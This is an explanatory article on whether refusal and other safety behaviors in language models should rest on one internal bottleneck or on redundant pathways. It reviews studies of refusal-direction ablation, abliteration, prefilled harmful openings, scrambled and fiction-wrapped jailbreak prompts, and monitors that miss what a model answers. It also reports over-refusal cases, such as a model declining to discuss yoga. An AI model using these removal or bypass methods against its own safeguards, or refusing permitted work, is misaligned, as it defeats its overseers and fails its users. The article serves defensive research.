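# Should safety behaviors be bottlenecked or redundant inside a model?

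## What bottlenecked and redundant mean, and why the two aims can conflict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire both dangerous capabilities and safety behaviors in training. Dangerous capabilities are knowledge or skills that could seriously help someone do harm, for example in virology or cyberattacks. Safety behaviors are trained tendencies to act safely, and the one researchers have studied most is refusing harmful requests. A model that refuses a question about weapons may still contain the answer, and anyone who removes the refusal can get it.

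Developers want safety behaviors that are hard for an attacker to remove and dangerous capabilities that are easy for developers to remove. Both aims depend on how the model produces a behavior. A behavior is bottlenecked if it depends on one small part of the model, so that disabling that part disables the behavior. It is redundant if several parts can each produce it with the others disabled.

### Weights, activations and directions

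A neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights until the network makes fewer mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations, the numbers that neurons compute from the input text, vary from one request to the next. Changing the weights therefore changes the model for every later request, while changing activations interferes with the run in progress.

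In pretraining, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, including any dangerous knowledge in the data. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. They may show it good answers to imitate, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. Most safety training happens at this stage, so developers are usually adding refusal to a model that already has the dangerous capability.

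At each layer, the activations for a given word form a list of several thousand numbers. We can treat this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the numbers. Much research on model internals starts from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that activations further along it express the concept more strongly.

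Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this idea to refusal. They ran chat models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations over each set, and took the difference:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as being requests written in English, and leaves the difference between them. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, erasing this one direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

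Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer, so their result shows that refusal depends on that direction, but not whether refusal sits in one layer or one cluster of weights. A behavior can depend on a single direction even when the weights that produce it are spread across the network. We therefore need to define "one small part" before we can call a behavior bottlenecked.

### Ablation, and what it can miss

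Erasing a direction is a form of ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see whether a behavior depends on it. Researchers can also ablate neurons, blocks of weights or attention heads (units that move information from one word to another). If the behavior stops, it depended on that part, but we can conclude much less if it continues.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why with two toy circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In an AND circuit, the output needs both A and B. Disabling either one breaks it, so ablation finds both. In an OR circuit, either A or B is enough. The output survives when only one is disabled, so an experimenter who tests one part at a time will conclude that neither matters. The reverse experiment starts from a run in which the behavior is absent and restores one part at a time. It finds both parts of an OR circuit but misses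 both parts of an AND circuit. The results differ because ablation tests whether a part is necessary, while restoration tests whether it is sufficient, and a part can be one without being the other.

Real models contain something like OR circuits. When researchers disabled an attention head that supplies the right name to complete a sentence, a backup head that normally contributes little took over. This compensation tends to be incomplete. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that it made up about 70% of the lost contribution, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists such backups among several signs that transformers, the networks behind most current language models, do not compute a result by one fixed route.

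Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, formalizes the problem for an idealized network in which several parts each add a value to a running total, and the sign of the total determines the output. Deleting a part shifts the total by that part's value. Replacing the value with the one from a contrasting input shifts the total by the difference between the two values. Khemais proves that neither shift bounds the other.

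The two tests can give opposite results for the same part. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two parts' outputs is above zero, and each part outputs 1 on a harmful request and −2 on a harmless one. Deleting either part during a harmful request leaves a total of 1, so the model still refuses and the part seems unnecessary. If the part's output is instead replaced with its value from the harmless request, the total drops to −1 and the model complies, which makes the part seem decisive. Khemais's proof covers the idealized network, and small trained transformers serve only as illustration, but the practical lesson agrees with the evidence on backup heads. When several parts carry a behavior, ablating them one at a time understates what each contributes. To show that a behavior is redundant, an experimenter has to disable parts in combination and check that the remaining parts still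 produce it.

### When several parts are not redundant

Many parts of a model can contribute to refusal without making it redundant, because disabling one of them may still be enough to stop the model from refusing harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and found that many of the directions were clearly different. But when they erased the direction derived from safety refusals, refusal also collapsed across other sets of harmful requests. It partly survived, at rates of roughly 30 to 50%, only for requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

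Coalson and Hong (2026) draw the same distinction in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, and conclude from ablations in four models that any redundancy among refusal features "is therefore not functional". They take their terms from safety engineering, where an electric door lock fails open if it releases in a power cut and fails closed if it stays shut. A model fails open if it answers harmful requests once part of its refusal machinery is disabled, and fails closed if it still refuses them. To make models fail closed, Coalson and Hong build in redundancy with their own training method. In principle, a model with a bottleneck could fail closed too, if it could not give any useful answer without the bottlenecked part.

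An example with invented figures shows the difference between having many parts and having many sufficient parts. A pathway here is a chain of internal computation that can produce a behavior by itself. Suppose a model has five pathways to refusal, and each fails half the time under some attack. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.5 to the fifth power, so refusal fails about 3% of the time. If the same five components instead form a single chain in which every link is necessary, refusal fails whenever any one of them does, which is about 97% of the time.

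The favorable figure depends mostly on the pathways failing independently. If there is also a 20% chance that some shared cause disables all five at once, the probability of total failure becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%, seven times the earlier figure. Adding more pathways hardly helps. Ten independent pathways would all fail in about 0.1% of cases, but with the shared cause the total stays just above 20%.

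Redundant pathways can all fail from one ordinary cause. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found one direction tracking whether a request is harmful and a separate one tracking refusal. A model could have five routes from the harmfulness signal to a refusal and still lose all of them if that signal failed. Retraining could also be a shared cause, since it can alter every pathway at once.

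Redundancy also makes the model refuse more harmless requests, because any one pathway can trigger a refusal on its own. If each of the five pathways wrongly fires on 2% of harmless requests, again independently, the model refuses nearly 10% of them.

### Three attackers

How much any of this matters depends on what the attacker can touch.

An attacker who can only write prompts uses the model through an app or programming interface, as an ordinary customer does. The company keeps the weights and can filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and patch the model. Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence in depth, and it is a form of redundancy outside the model. The model's internal structure still matters because a prompt changes the activations, although it doesn't change the weights. Coalson and Hong tested six types of attack prompt and found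 that all of them weakened activity along the refusal direction in most cases.

An attacker who can fine-tune through a company's service has more power. The customer supplies examples, the company trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer then uses that copy. The weights change, but the customer never sees them and cannot ablate any part of the model. The company can screen the examples, adjust the training and repair the result afterwards. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, and existing active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, according to a notice headed *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

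An attacker who holds a model's weights can do anything to the model that its developer can. Anyone can get this access by downloading an open-weight model, and a thief could get it by stealing the weights of a closed one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. They estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so an attacker can get a capable model without stealing it. The developer cannot recall a copy once it is out. Whoever runs that copy can leave out external filters, so the only protection left is whatever training built into the weights.

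In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use "tampering" to mean changes to a model's weights or internal activations that undermine its safeguards. This can happen by accident, as when a business fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and erodes its refusals. In their tests of deliberate tampering, they look for attacks that leave the model's general abilities largely intact, with a drop of at most 10% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The cap matters because a badly damaged model may stop refusing but be too incompetent to help anyone do harm.

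No known safeguard is permanent against someone who holds the model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) state in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can only hope to make the work onerous. Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of how much data and computation an attacker needs to undo a safeguard, and how much ability the model loses in the process. A structure that makes a safeguard harder to bypass with prompts may add little difficulty for someone who can retrain the whole network.

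### The argument that the aims conflict

A developer who wants to cut a dangerous capability out of a finished model works with the same object as an attacker who has downloaded it, and with many of the same tools. That overlap is the source of the tension, which one can set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Safety behaviors should be hard to remove.
2. Dangerous capabilities should be easy to remove.
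3. Concentrating anything in one small part of a model makes it easier to remove, whoever does the removing.
4. Ordinary training gives the developer no separate control over how the model stores safety behaviors and how it stores dangerous capabilities.

If all four hold, a developer cannot count on achieving both aims. When everything in a model is concentrated, the developer can delete a capability cleanly, but an attacker can delete refusal just as easily. Spreading everything out protects refusal and the dangerous knowledge alike. The argument does not rule out the good combination, redundant safety with concentrated capabilities, which training might produce by luck. Training might equally produce the worst combination, in which safety depends on one small part and dangerous knowledge is spread across the whole network.

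The first two premises state goals, and each needs a qualification. A safety behavior that is hard for attackers to disable may also be hard for its developer to correct, for instance when the model refuses too many innocent questions. Removing a capability achieves little if an attacker can easily train it back in. A developer can also leave less to remove by data filtering, which means taking dangerous material out of the training data before training.

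Premise 3 is nearly a truism for ablation, but it is much less certain for retraining. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of it in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They traced safety in two Llama 2 chat models to regions making up about 3% of the weights, and suggested that this sparseness may explain why safety breaks so easily. But freezing those regions during fine-tuning protected safety only against minor changes to the model. They suspected that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safeguards. If that is right, an attacker who retrains a model may not need to find the bottleneck, and removing the bottleneck may not stop that attacker. The question "Is trained safety concentrated, and is that why it breaks?" tests this premise.

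The main support for premise 4 is how developers train models now. Coalson and Hong observe that training rewards a model for refusing but doesn't constrain how the refusal is structured inside. Similarly, the pretraining objective scores the model's output and doesn't specify which weights should hold the knowledge behind it. These are common practices, but they can change. Some methods deliberately train in several pathways to refusal, and others try to confine a capability to known weights. Whether premise 4 holds depends on whether the two kinds of method can work together in a single network, which is the subject of "Can one model have both redundant safety and removable capabilities?"

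## The case for spreading safety over independent pathways

Suppressing one direction is enough to disable refusal in current chat models, so Coalson and Hong argue that developers should deliberately design the internal structure of refusal. Their approach, fail-closed alignment, trains a model to develop several pathways that can each produce a refusal alone.

The argument also relies on their finding that very different attack prompts weaken activity along the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) tested whether this weakening causes the attacks to succeed or is only a side effect. They took prompts that had already defeated three chat models and reset activity along the refusal direction to its usual level for harmful requests. Success rates then dropped sharply for all four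 types of attack. If such different attacks all work by weakening the same direction, a model that no longer depends on that direction should resist them all, perhaps including attacks that nobody has devised yet.

### How fail-closed training works

The method makes a model practise refusing with parts of its refusal machinery switched off. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the refusal direction that the model currently uses. Coalson and Hong start from the difference in mean activations and refine it with an optimization procedure from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), which searches for a direction that triggers refusal when added and prevents it when removed. They keep only directions that are not combinations of earlier ones.
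2. Suppress that direction together with every direction from earlier rounds. The suppression covers all layers and all positions in the text, but only while the model processes harmful training requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, and to go on answering harmless ones as before.

Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds on each model and kept the version with the lowest attack success on a separate set of 50 harmful requests. Step 2 is the main difference from earlier defenses. If training suppressed only the newest direction, the model could pass each round by reusing an older one.

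The training objective has two parts, which we can write as a loss that training tries to make small:

loss = −log P(refusal | harmful request, directions 1 to k suppressed) + λ × KL(original model ‖ trained model, on harmless requests)

In the first part, P is the probability that the model assigns to a suitable refusal in round k, with all k directions suppressed. The loss grows as that probability falls, so the model has to find another way to produce the refusal. On its own, this part would also reward a model that refused everything.

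The second part penalizes that shortcut. It uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Here it compares the original and trained models' predictions for each next word of a harmless answer, with nothing suppressed. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. With λ at 0, one small model, Gemma2-2B, complied with only 40.8% of harmless prompts. With λ at 2, it complied with 94.5%, but attack success rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. Coalson and Hong set λ to 1.

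The training set paired 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 4,700 harmless ones, including 200 that looked dangerous, with helpful answers. In most cases the original model wrote the answers, because training on another model's answers would also teach it that model's style. On Gemma2-2B, using another model's answers nearly doubled attack success.

### What the tests found

Coalson and Hong trained five chat models with 2 to 14 billion weights and attacked each with six kinds of prompt, some written by people and some by automated search. They compared their method with augmented refusal training, DeepRefusal, and two forms of adversarial training, in which the developer looks for disturbances that make the model misbehave and trains it to withstand them. Continuous adversarial training disturbs the numerical encoding of the prompt, and latent adversarial training disturbs activations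 deeper in the network.

The table gives averages over the five models, in percent, calculated from Coalson and Hong's results for each model.

| Defense | Attack success | Compliance with ordinary harmless prompts | Compliance with harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 98.4 | 92.4 |
| Augmented refusal training | 11.1 | 96.8 | 58.8 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4.5 | 94.7 | 46.4 |
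| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 94.2 | 59.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1 | 94.0 | 61.2 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 97.5 | 79.6 |

Averaging the two compliance columns gives 88.5% for fail-closed alignment and between 70.5 and 77.8% for the other defenses.

On attack success, the lead over latent adversarial training is 0.44 percentage points, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.051). Latent adversarial training did about as well without identifying refusal directions or being designed to multiply them, so the prompt tests cannot show that redundancy is what protects a model.

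Ablation shows a clearer difference between the two methods. Coalson and Hong computed a new difference-in-means direction in each defended version of Llama3-8B and suppressed it. The version with latent adversarial training then answered 51.5% of harmful requests, while the fail-closed version answered none. So a model can resist adversarial prompts very well and still have a bottleneck, which matters once an attacker can reach its activations or weights. On Gemma2-9B, however, both versions kept refusing.

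The most direct test of redundancy was to suppress all ten directions that Llama3-8B had learned during fail-closed training, which raised attack success only from 0 to 1%. As a control, Coalson and Hong trained another copy in which each round suppressed only the newest direction. This copy also learned several directions that could trigger refusal, but suppressing them all raised attack success to 97%. The control had many refusal directions, but not many that could each maintain refusal when the others were suppressed. The difference came from suppressing the earlier directions during training.

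The fail-closed model's ten directions should not be counted as ten pathways, however. When Coalson and Hong added the directions one at a time to harmless requests, three cut compliance below 10% and two more cut it below 80%. The last five directions showed almost no activity on any type of prompt. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions cannot find. If so, part of the redundancy comes from mechanisms that nobody has identified.

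The model's last round of training had also suppressed the same ten directions as this test. Suppressing a single newly optimized direction did more damage, with attacks succeeding 17% of the time in the finished Llama3-8B, compared with 93% in the undefended model. In three other fail-closed models, the same test gave success rates between 0 and 1.5%.

The pathways are not fully independent under attack either. Five directions in the fail-closed Llama3-8B respond to harmful requests, and the same attack prompts weakened all five. Two of the automated attacks reduced activity along the first two directions by 53 to 58% and along the other three by 25 to 45%. Enough activity remained for the model to refuse in nearly every case.

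In four models, Coalson and Hong also disabled increasing numbers of the neurons that mattered for safety but not for general ability. Three of the undefended models reached 85% attack success while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tasks. None of the fail-closed models passed 85% before losing about 19% of that accuracy. Training against the loss of directions had apparently also spread refusal over more neurons, or at least tied it more closely to neurons needed for other tasks.

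The worst result with ordinary attack prompts came from Gemma2-9B. An attack that scrambles the word order of a request succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed version, compared with 0% against latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal. Coalson and Hong suggest that a larger model may be better at unscrambling the request, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time on Qwen2.5-14B, which is larger. Other failures came from requests wrapped in fiction or training exercises. Extra pathways to refusal could not help in these cases because the model did not detect the harm.

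Attackers can also improve their odds by trying many random variations of a request. When Coalson and Hong tried up to 7,200 variations of each request, at least one succeeded for 14% of requests on the fail-closed Llama2-7B and 12% on Gemma2-2B, compared with 98% and 82% on the undefended models.

No experiment in the main text or appendices includes an attacker who retrains a fail-closed model. The results therefore establish redundancy only against prompts and suppression. "Does redundancy survive an attacker who can retrain the model?" discusses retraining.

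### Suppressing one direction during training

Two earlier methods also train models to refuse with the refusal direction suppressed, but they suppress one direction at a time. One is refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), by Yu and colleagues. Every four training steps, they recompute the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because it shifts as the weights change. They then remove it at every layer on a random share of the harmful training examples. They try to duplicate the direction, since the model needs a second way to recognize harm when the most obvious one is missing.

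In tests of ReFAT, suppressing the refusal direction produced harmful answers to 53.3% of requests on Llama3-8B and 92.8% on Gemma-7B before the training, and 10.4% and 18.8% after it. The remaining failures included attack prompts that pushed the model into Italian or slang. The harmless requests used to compute the direction were in ordinary English, so the backup may be only partial, with less protection outside ordinary English.

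DeepRefusal, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computes the refusal direction once and then suppresses it at random places during training. In each training pass, every layer has a 50% chance of being selected, and every text position within a selected layer has a 50% chance of being selected too. This removes the direction from about a quarter of layer-position pairs, and the pairs change from pass to pass. Because no particular layer reliably supplies the refusal signal, the model learns to rebuild it in later layers. DeepRefusal duplicates refusal mainly across layers and positions, whereas fail-closed training duplicates it across directions.

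On Llama3-8B, Xie and colleagues cut attack success under direction suppression from 92.5% to 0.2%. On Llama2-7B, 36.9% of attacks still succeeded. Coalson and Hong later measured higher attack success in their own version of the Llama3-8B test. Attacks on the DeepRefusal model succeeded 16% of the time when they suppressed a difference-in-means direction and 37.5% when they suppressed an optimized one. The second figure is about twice that for fail-closed training, which favors suppressing several directions in training over suppressing one, at least on this model.

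The evidence for ReFAT is harder to weigh. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results. Xie and colleagues tried a variant of DeepRefusal that recomputes the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does. They found the recomputed directions unstable, and attacks that suppressed the direction succeeded 75.8% of the time. Both results suggest that ReFAT depends on details of the set-up, though neither is a full replication.

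The same idea works with neurons in place of directions. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes training that disables the neurons contributing most to refusal, so the rest of the network must learn to refuse without them. The training also disables other neurons at random. Without this, refusal could concentrate in another small group of neurons, creating a new bottleneck.

### Carrying safety further into the answer

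A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on those before it. Safety can therefore have a bottleneck in the text as well as in the network. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

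P(harmful answer) = P(harmful first token) × P(rest of the answer | harmful first token)

Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor and leaving the second one large. The answer is then safe only if it opens safely. Qi and colleagues found that a refusal at the opening can by itself prevent most harmful answers. A Llama 2 base model with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when they started its answer with an apology and the beginning of a refusal.

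Conversely, an attacker who controls the start of the answer can supply a harmful opening, which the model tends to continue. To counter this, Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on recovery examples, in which an answer begins with up to 100 harmful tokens and then turns into a refusal. With a harmful opening of 40 tokens, attack success fell from 57% to 4.5%. On the same set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks that search for disruptive text to add to the prompt fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model remained vulnerable to deliberate harmful fine-tuning.

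Recovery examples duplicate refusal across positions in the text, so the model has another chance to stop at each later position, although the same internal mechanism may do the stopping every time. Experiments by Xie and colleagues on Llama3-8B show that redundancy across positions and redundancy across internal mechanisms do little for each other. The researchers tested DeepRefusal, which combines recovery examples with random suppression of the refusal direction, and also tested each ingredient separately. The table gives attack success in percent.

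| Training | Refusal direction suppressed | Harmful opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| Recovery examples only | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| Random suppression only | 0.0 | 83.7 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each ingredient protected the model against the failure it was trained on and gave little protection against the other. Fail-closed training has the same gap on this model. Coalson and Hong's version of Llama3-8B had the lowest average attack success of their five models on prompts, at 0.5%, yet harmful openings succeeded 83.5 to 87.5% of the time. Three of the other fail-closed models kept attack success at or below 5.5% in that test, but the Llama3-8B result means a developer cannot assume that several refusal directions will also protect the later parts of an answer.

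*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for why ordinary training leaves those later parts vulnerable. Once a model has written the opening of a refusal, the rest follows almost automatically, so the model learns little from the later words of a training example. The paper also argues that harmful text at any point in an answer can lead the model to produce more of it. If that is right, strengthening a fixed stretch at the beginning only moves the weak point later in the answer.

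*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) prompts the model to judge its answer again partway through. The model's activations separate harmful from harmless content more clearly at the markers that open an assistant's turn than at the words of the answer, and inserting such a marker mid-answer brings that judgment back. This repeats the same check at many positions rather than adding an independent one, so anything that disabled the check would probably disable every repetition. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead intervenes early, replacing the opening refusal with an explicit assessment and decision, which is closer to the case for a single point of control.

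The wording of refusals may also matter. Many models refuse with a short stock phrase, and Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates the internal signal. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, they trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights to give longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. They then tested the models against abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove the refusal direction. After abliteration, the retrained models still refused 91 to 97% of harmful requests, while the original models refused 14 to 21%.

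Training on longer refusals is meant to duplicate the refusal signal across many words, and through them across many directions. Measurements inside the models fit that account. In the smallest model, abliteration normally shrank the distance between average activations on harmful and harmless requests by 38%, but only by 13% after this training. Abliteration also harmed other abilities more after the training, lowering Llama 2's score on a general knowledge test by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 points for the original model.

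These results show that one direction no longer controls refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, so they did not test whether the overview, the refusal and the reason can each keep the model safe alone. The method also makes refusals longer than many users would want.

### Hiding the refusal direction

A developer can also make the refusal direction harder to find without adding any pathways. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights of a finished model so that many of its layers produce a small random pattern, called an alias, where they would normally produce activity along the refusal direction. Truong then adjusts the parts of later layers that read this activity so that they respond much as they did before. An attacker who compares activations on harmful and harmless requests should find a weaker trace of the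 direction.

Refusal aliases vary the form in which the layers pass on one signal but do not duplicate that signal, so a model could still depend on it completely. Truong acknowledges that the method does not strengthen refusal itself and suggests combining it with methods that do.

The results differ between the two models Truong tested. On a scale where higher scores mean more refusal, abliteration lowered the ordinary Llama-3-8B from 10.0 to 5.7, while the version with aliases scored 7.8 after the attack. Llama's general abilities barely changed. Aliases helped Gemma-2-9B much more, raising its score after abliteration from −16.0 to −1.3, but this was still far below its score of 7.1 before the attack. The edit also cut Gemma's accuracy on school-level mathematics problems from 56% to 34%.

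Truong tested only one way of extracting the direction and notes that more sophisticated searches might get around the disguise. The developer also has to apply the defense before first releasing the weights, because anyone with an unedited copy can ignore it. Hiding a bottleneck may make a standard attack harder, but it gives less assurance than building a model that keeps refusing after an attacker finds and removes the direction.

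### Do more pathways mean more refusals of harmless requests?

The earlier calculation, in which more pathways produce more false alarms, holds each pathway's error rate fixed, but training can lower that rate. The drift penalty in fail-closed training applies to the model's final output on harmless prompts, so it discourages false alarms from every pathway, however many there are.

Coalson and Hong's experiment with the number of rounds is the best evidence that this works. On Gemma2-2B, attack success fell from 54.8% with no rounds to 1.2% after seven, while compliance with harmless prompts stayed stable. If each new pathway had made the model wrongly refuse more harmless prompts, compliance should have dropped with each round.

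Fail-closed training still makes models less helpful, mainly on harmless prompts that look harmful. Average compliance with these prompts fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. It fell from 72% to 46% on Llama2-7B and from 100% to 76% on Gemma2-9B, but rose from 94% to 96% on Qwen2.5-14B. Each model was tested on only 50 such prompts, so a single answer moves its figure by two points. Small changes like the rise on Qwen2.5-14B therefore mean little, though the large drops are real.

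The number of pathways is probably not the main cause of these refusals. All four rival defenses refused more of these prompts on average, although none is designed to build as many pathways. Training details also matter. When Coalson and Hong trained a small set of added weights, equal to about 5% of the total, instead of all of Gemma2-9B, the model's average compliance on both kinds of harmless prompt rose from 86.1% to 94.4%, with similar resistance to attack. On the newer Granite-4.1-8B, the fail-closed version answered every prompt that only looked harmful, while DeepRefusal answered 38% of them and was slightly more resistant to attack.

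Pushing redundancy too hard can nevertheless make a model refuse more harmless requests, as critics expect. Xie and colleagues varied the probability of suppression in DeepRefusal on Llama3-8B. The model refused 20% of a set of harmless test prompts without suppression, 28.5% at a probability of 0.5, and 49.5% at a probability of 1. Attack success under direction suppression was still above 70% at a probability of 0.3 but had fallen below 4% at 0.5, before most of the rise in false refusals. A developer can therefore get most of the protection with a moderate rise in false refusals, but has to measure both to find the right setting.

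A harder version of the objection is that redundancy can make the remaining mistakes more difficult to correct. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) proposes that a model's refusal should be widely distributed, separable from its general abilities and correctable through local edits. It presents these aims as a trilemma and notes that repair is complicated because the directions behind mistaken refusals vary from task to task. A developer may be able to correct a mistaken refusal by adjusting the one pathway that causes it, but if several pathways can each cause the same mistake, the model will still refuse after one is adjusted, and the developer may have to retrain it.

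## The case for a single, explicit point of safety control

Mistaken refusals should be easier to correct if a model makes its safety decision in one known place, where developers can read, test and change it. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. With an explicit decision point, its developers can check whether it misclassified the question as harmful or refused for some other reason. In an ordinary chat model, both faults produce the same refusal.

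### An explicit safety bit

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, built such a decision point into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion weights. They inserted a new module halfway through its layers, which works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the activations coming from the lower layers. It takes in the whole prompt at once, whereas the model's ordinary layers let each word draw only on the words before it.
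2. A linear layer turns the result into a short list of numbers, and the module converts these into bits, each 0 or 1. The safety bit is 1 if its number is above zero, and 0 otherwise.
3. Another block feeds the bits to the upper layers, which write a helpful answer if the safety bit is 1 and a refusal if it is 0.

The safety bit keeps the same value for the whole answer. Developers can read it to see how the model classified a request, or set it by hand.

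Feng and colleagues first froze the original model and trained the encoder and linear layer to classify 18,000 harmless prompts and 18,000 harmful ones. They then froze this classifier and trained the upper half of the model on 9,000 harmless requests, each paired once with a helpful answer and a safety bit of 1, and once with a stock refusal and a safety bit of 0. Because the request was the same in both cases, only the bit determined whether the model should answer or refuse.

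They tested the result on 250 harmless prompts, many with alarming words in them, and 200 harmful prompts. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| Safety bit set to 1 by hand | 95.2 | 39.0 |
| Safety bit set to 0 by hand | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Safety bit set by the classifier | 32.8 | 99.5 |

The bit works well as a switch, but the classifier that normally sets it is poor. The classifier made the model refuse two-thirds of the harmless prompts, including a question about killing a Python process. An explicit decision is still useful because it makes the fault easier to locate. With the bit set to 1 by hand, the model answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts, so the fault is in the classifier, and developers could retrain that part alone. Feng and colleagues expect more varied training data to help,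 but they have not tested this.

Across three sets of harmful questions, each asked in four styles, the average attack success rate fell from 24.1% in the original model to 2.2% with the module. Attacks succeeded 16.6% of the time on a comparison model trained on the same helpful answers without the module. Some of the improvement probably comes from refusing almost anything that looks suspicious. The module also cut accuracy on school-level mathematics problems from 36.1% to 24.0%, while the comparison model scored 33.6%. All these results come from one very small model.

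### Adjusting, monitoring and repairing refusal

A bit has only two settings, and developers often want finer control. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a Llama 3 model to begin every response with a special marker, one for refusals and another for answers. Before writing anything else, the model assigns a probability to the refusal marker, and it refuses if that probability exceeds a threshold:

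refuse if P(refusal marker | request) > T

Raising T makes the model refuse less often, without retraining. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal markers for different categories, such as unsafe requests and incomplete requests, so a developer can relax refusals in one category without changing the others.

A threshold doesn't remove the trade-off between mistaken refusals and harmful answers. In tests of another adjustable system, *RISA* (2026) found that raising the refusal threshold slightly reduced mistaken refusals but could make the model less safe. Each model also needed its own setting.

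Ordinary models are harder to correct at a single point. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) added expressions of distress to harmless requests, which raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 5.7% to 22.9%. Shifting the activations back along one refusal direction lowered the rate only to 20.3%, while shifting them along a group of related features lowered it to 18.8%. On Llama-3.1-8B, with no emotional wording, shifting activations along one direction cut mistaken refusals from 18.2% to 13.0%, while shifting them along a group of features cut them to 3.7%. Developers who want one reliable control may therefore have to build it in, as Feng and colleagues did.

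Monitoring needs less rebuilding because a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can read signals that an ordinary model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that detecting misuse this way takes less compute than having a second language model process all the text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, at a threshold meant to flag no more than 5% of harmless records.

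However, probes need maintenance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests stayed about as accurate when researchers moved them from a base model to two models derived from it. But a threshold chosen on one set of prompts did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

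A more basic problem is that a monitor that reads the model's own judgment can share its mistakes. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors, three of which read the model's activations. At a common threshold, every monitor caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The model's internal signal of harm was weak for the requests it answered, so monitors built on that signal tended to miss them. A safety bit would have the same problem, because when the classifier misjudges a harmful request as safe, the model answers it and the log records "safe". A separate text monitor was easier to improve, and further training raised the share of answered harmful requests that it caught from 24% to 89%, though false alarms also increased.

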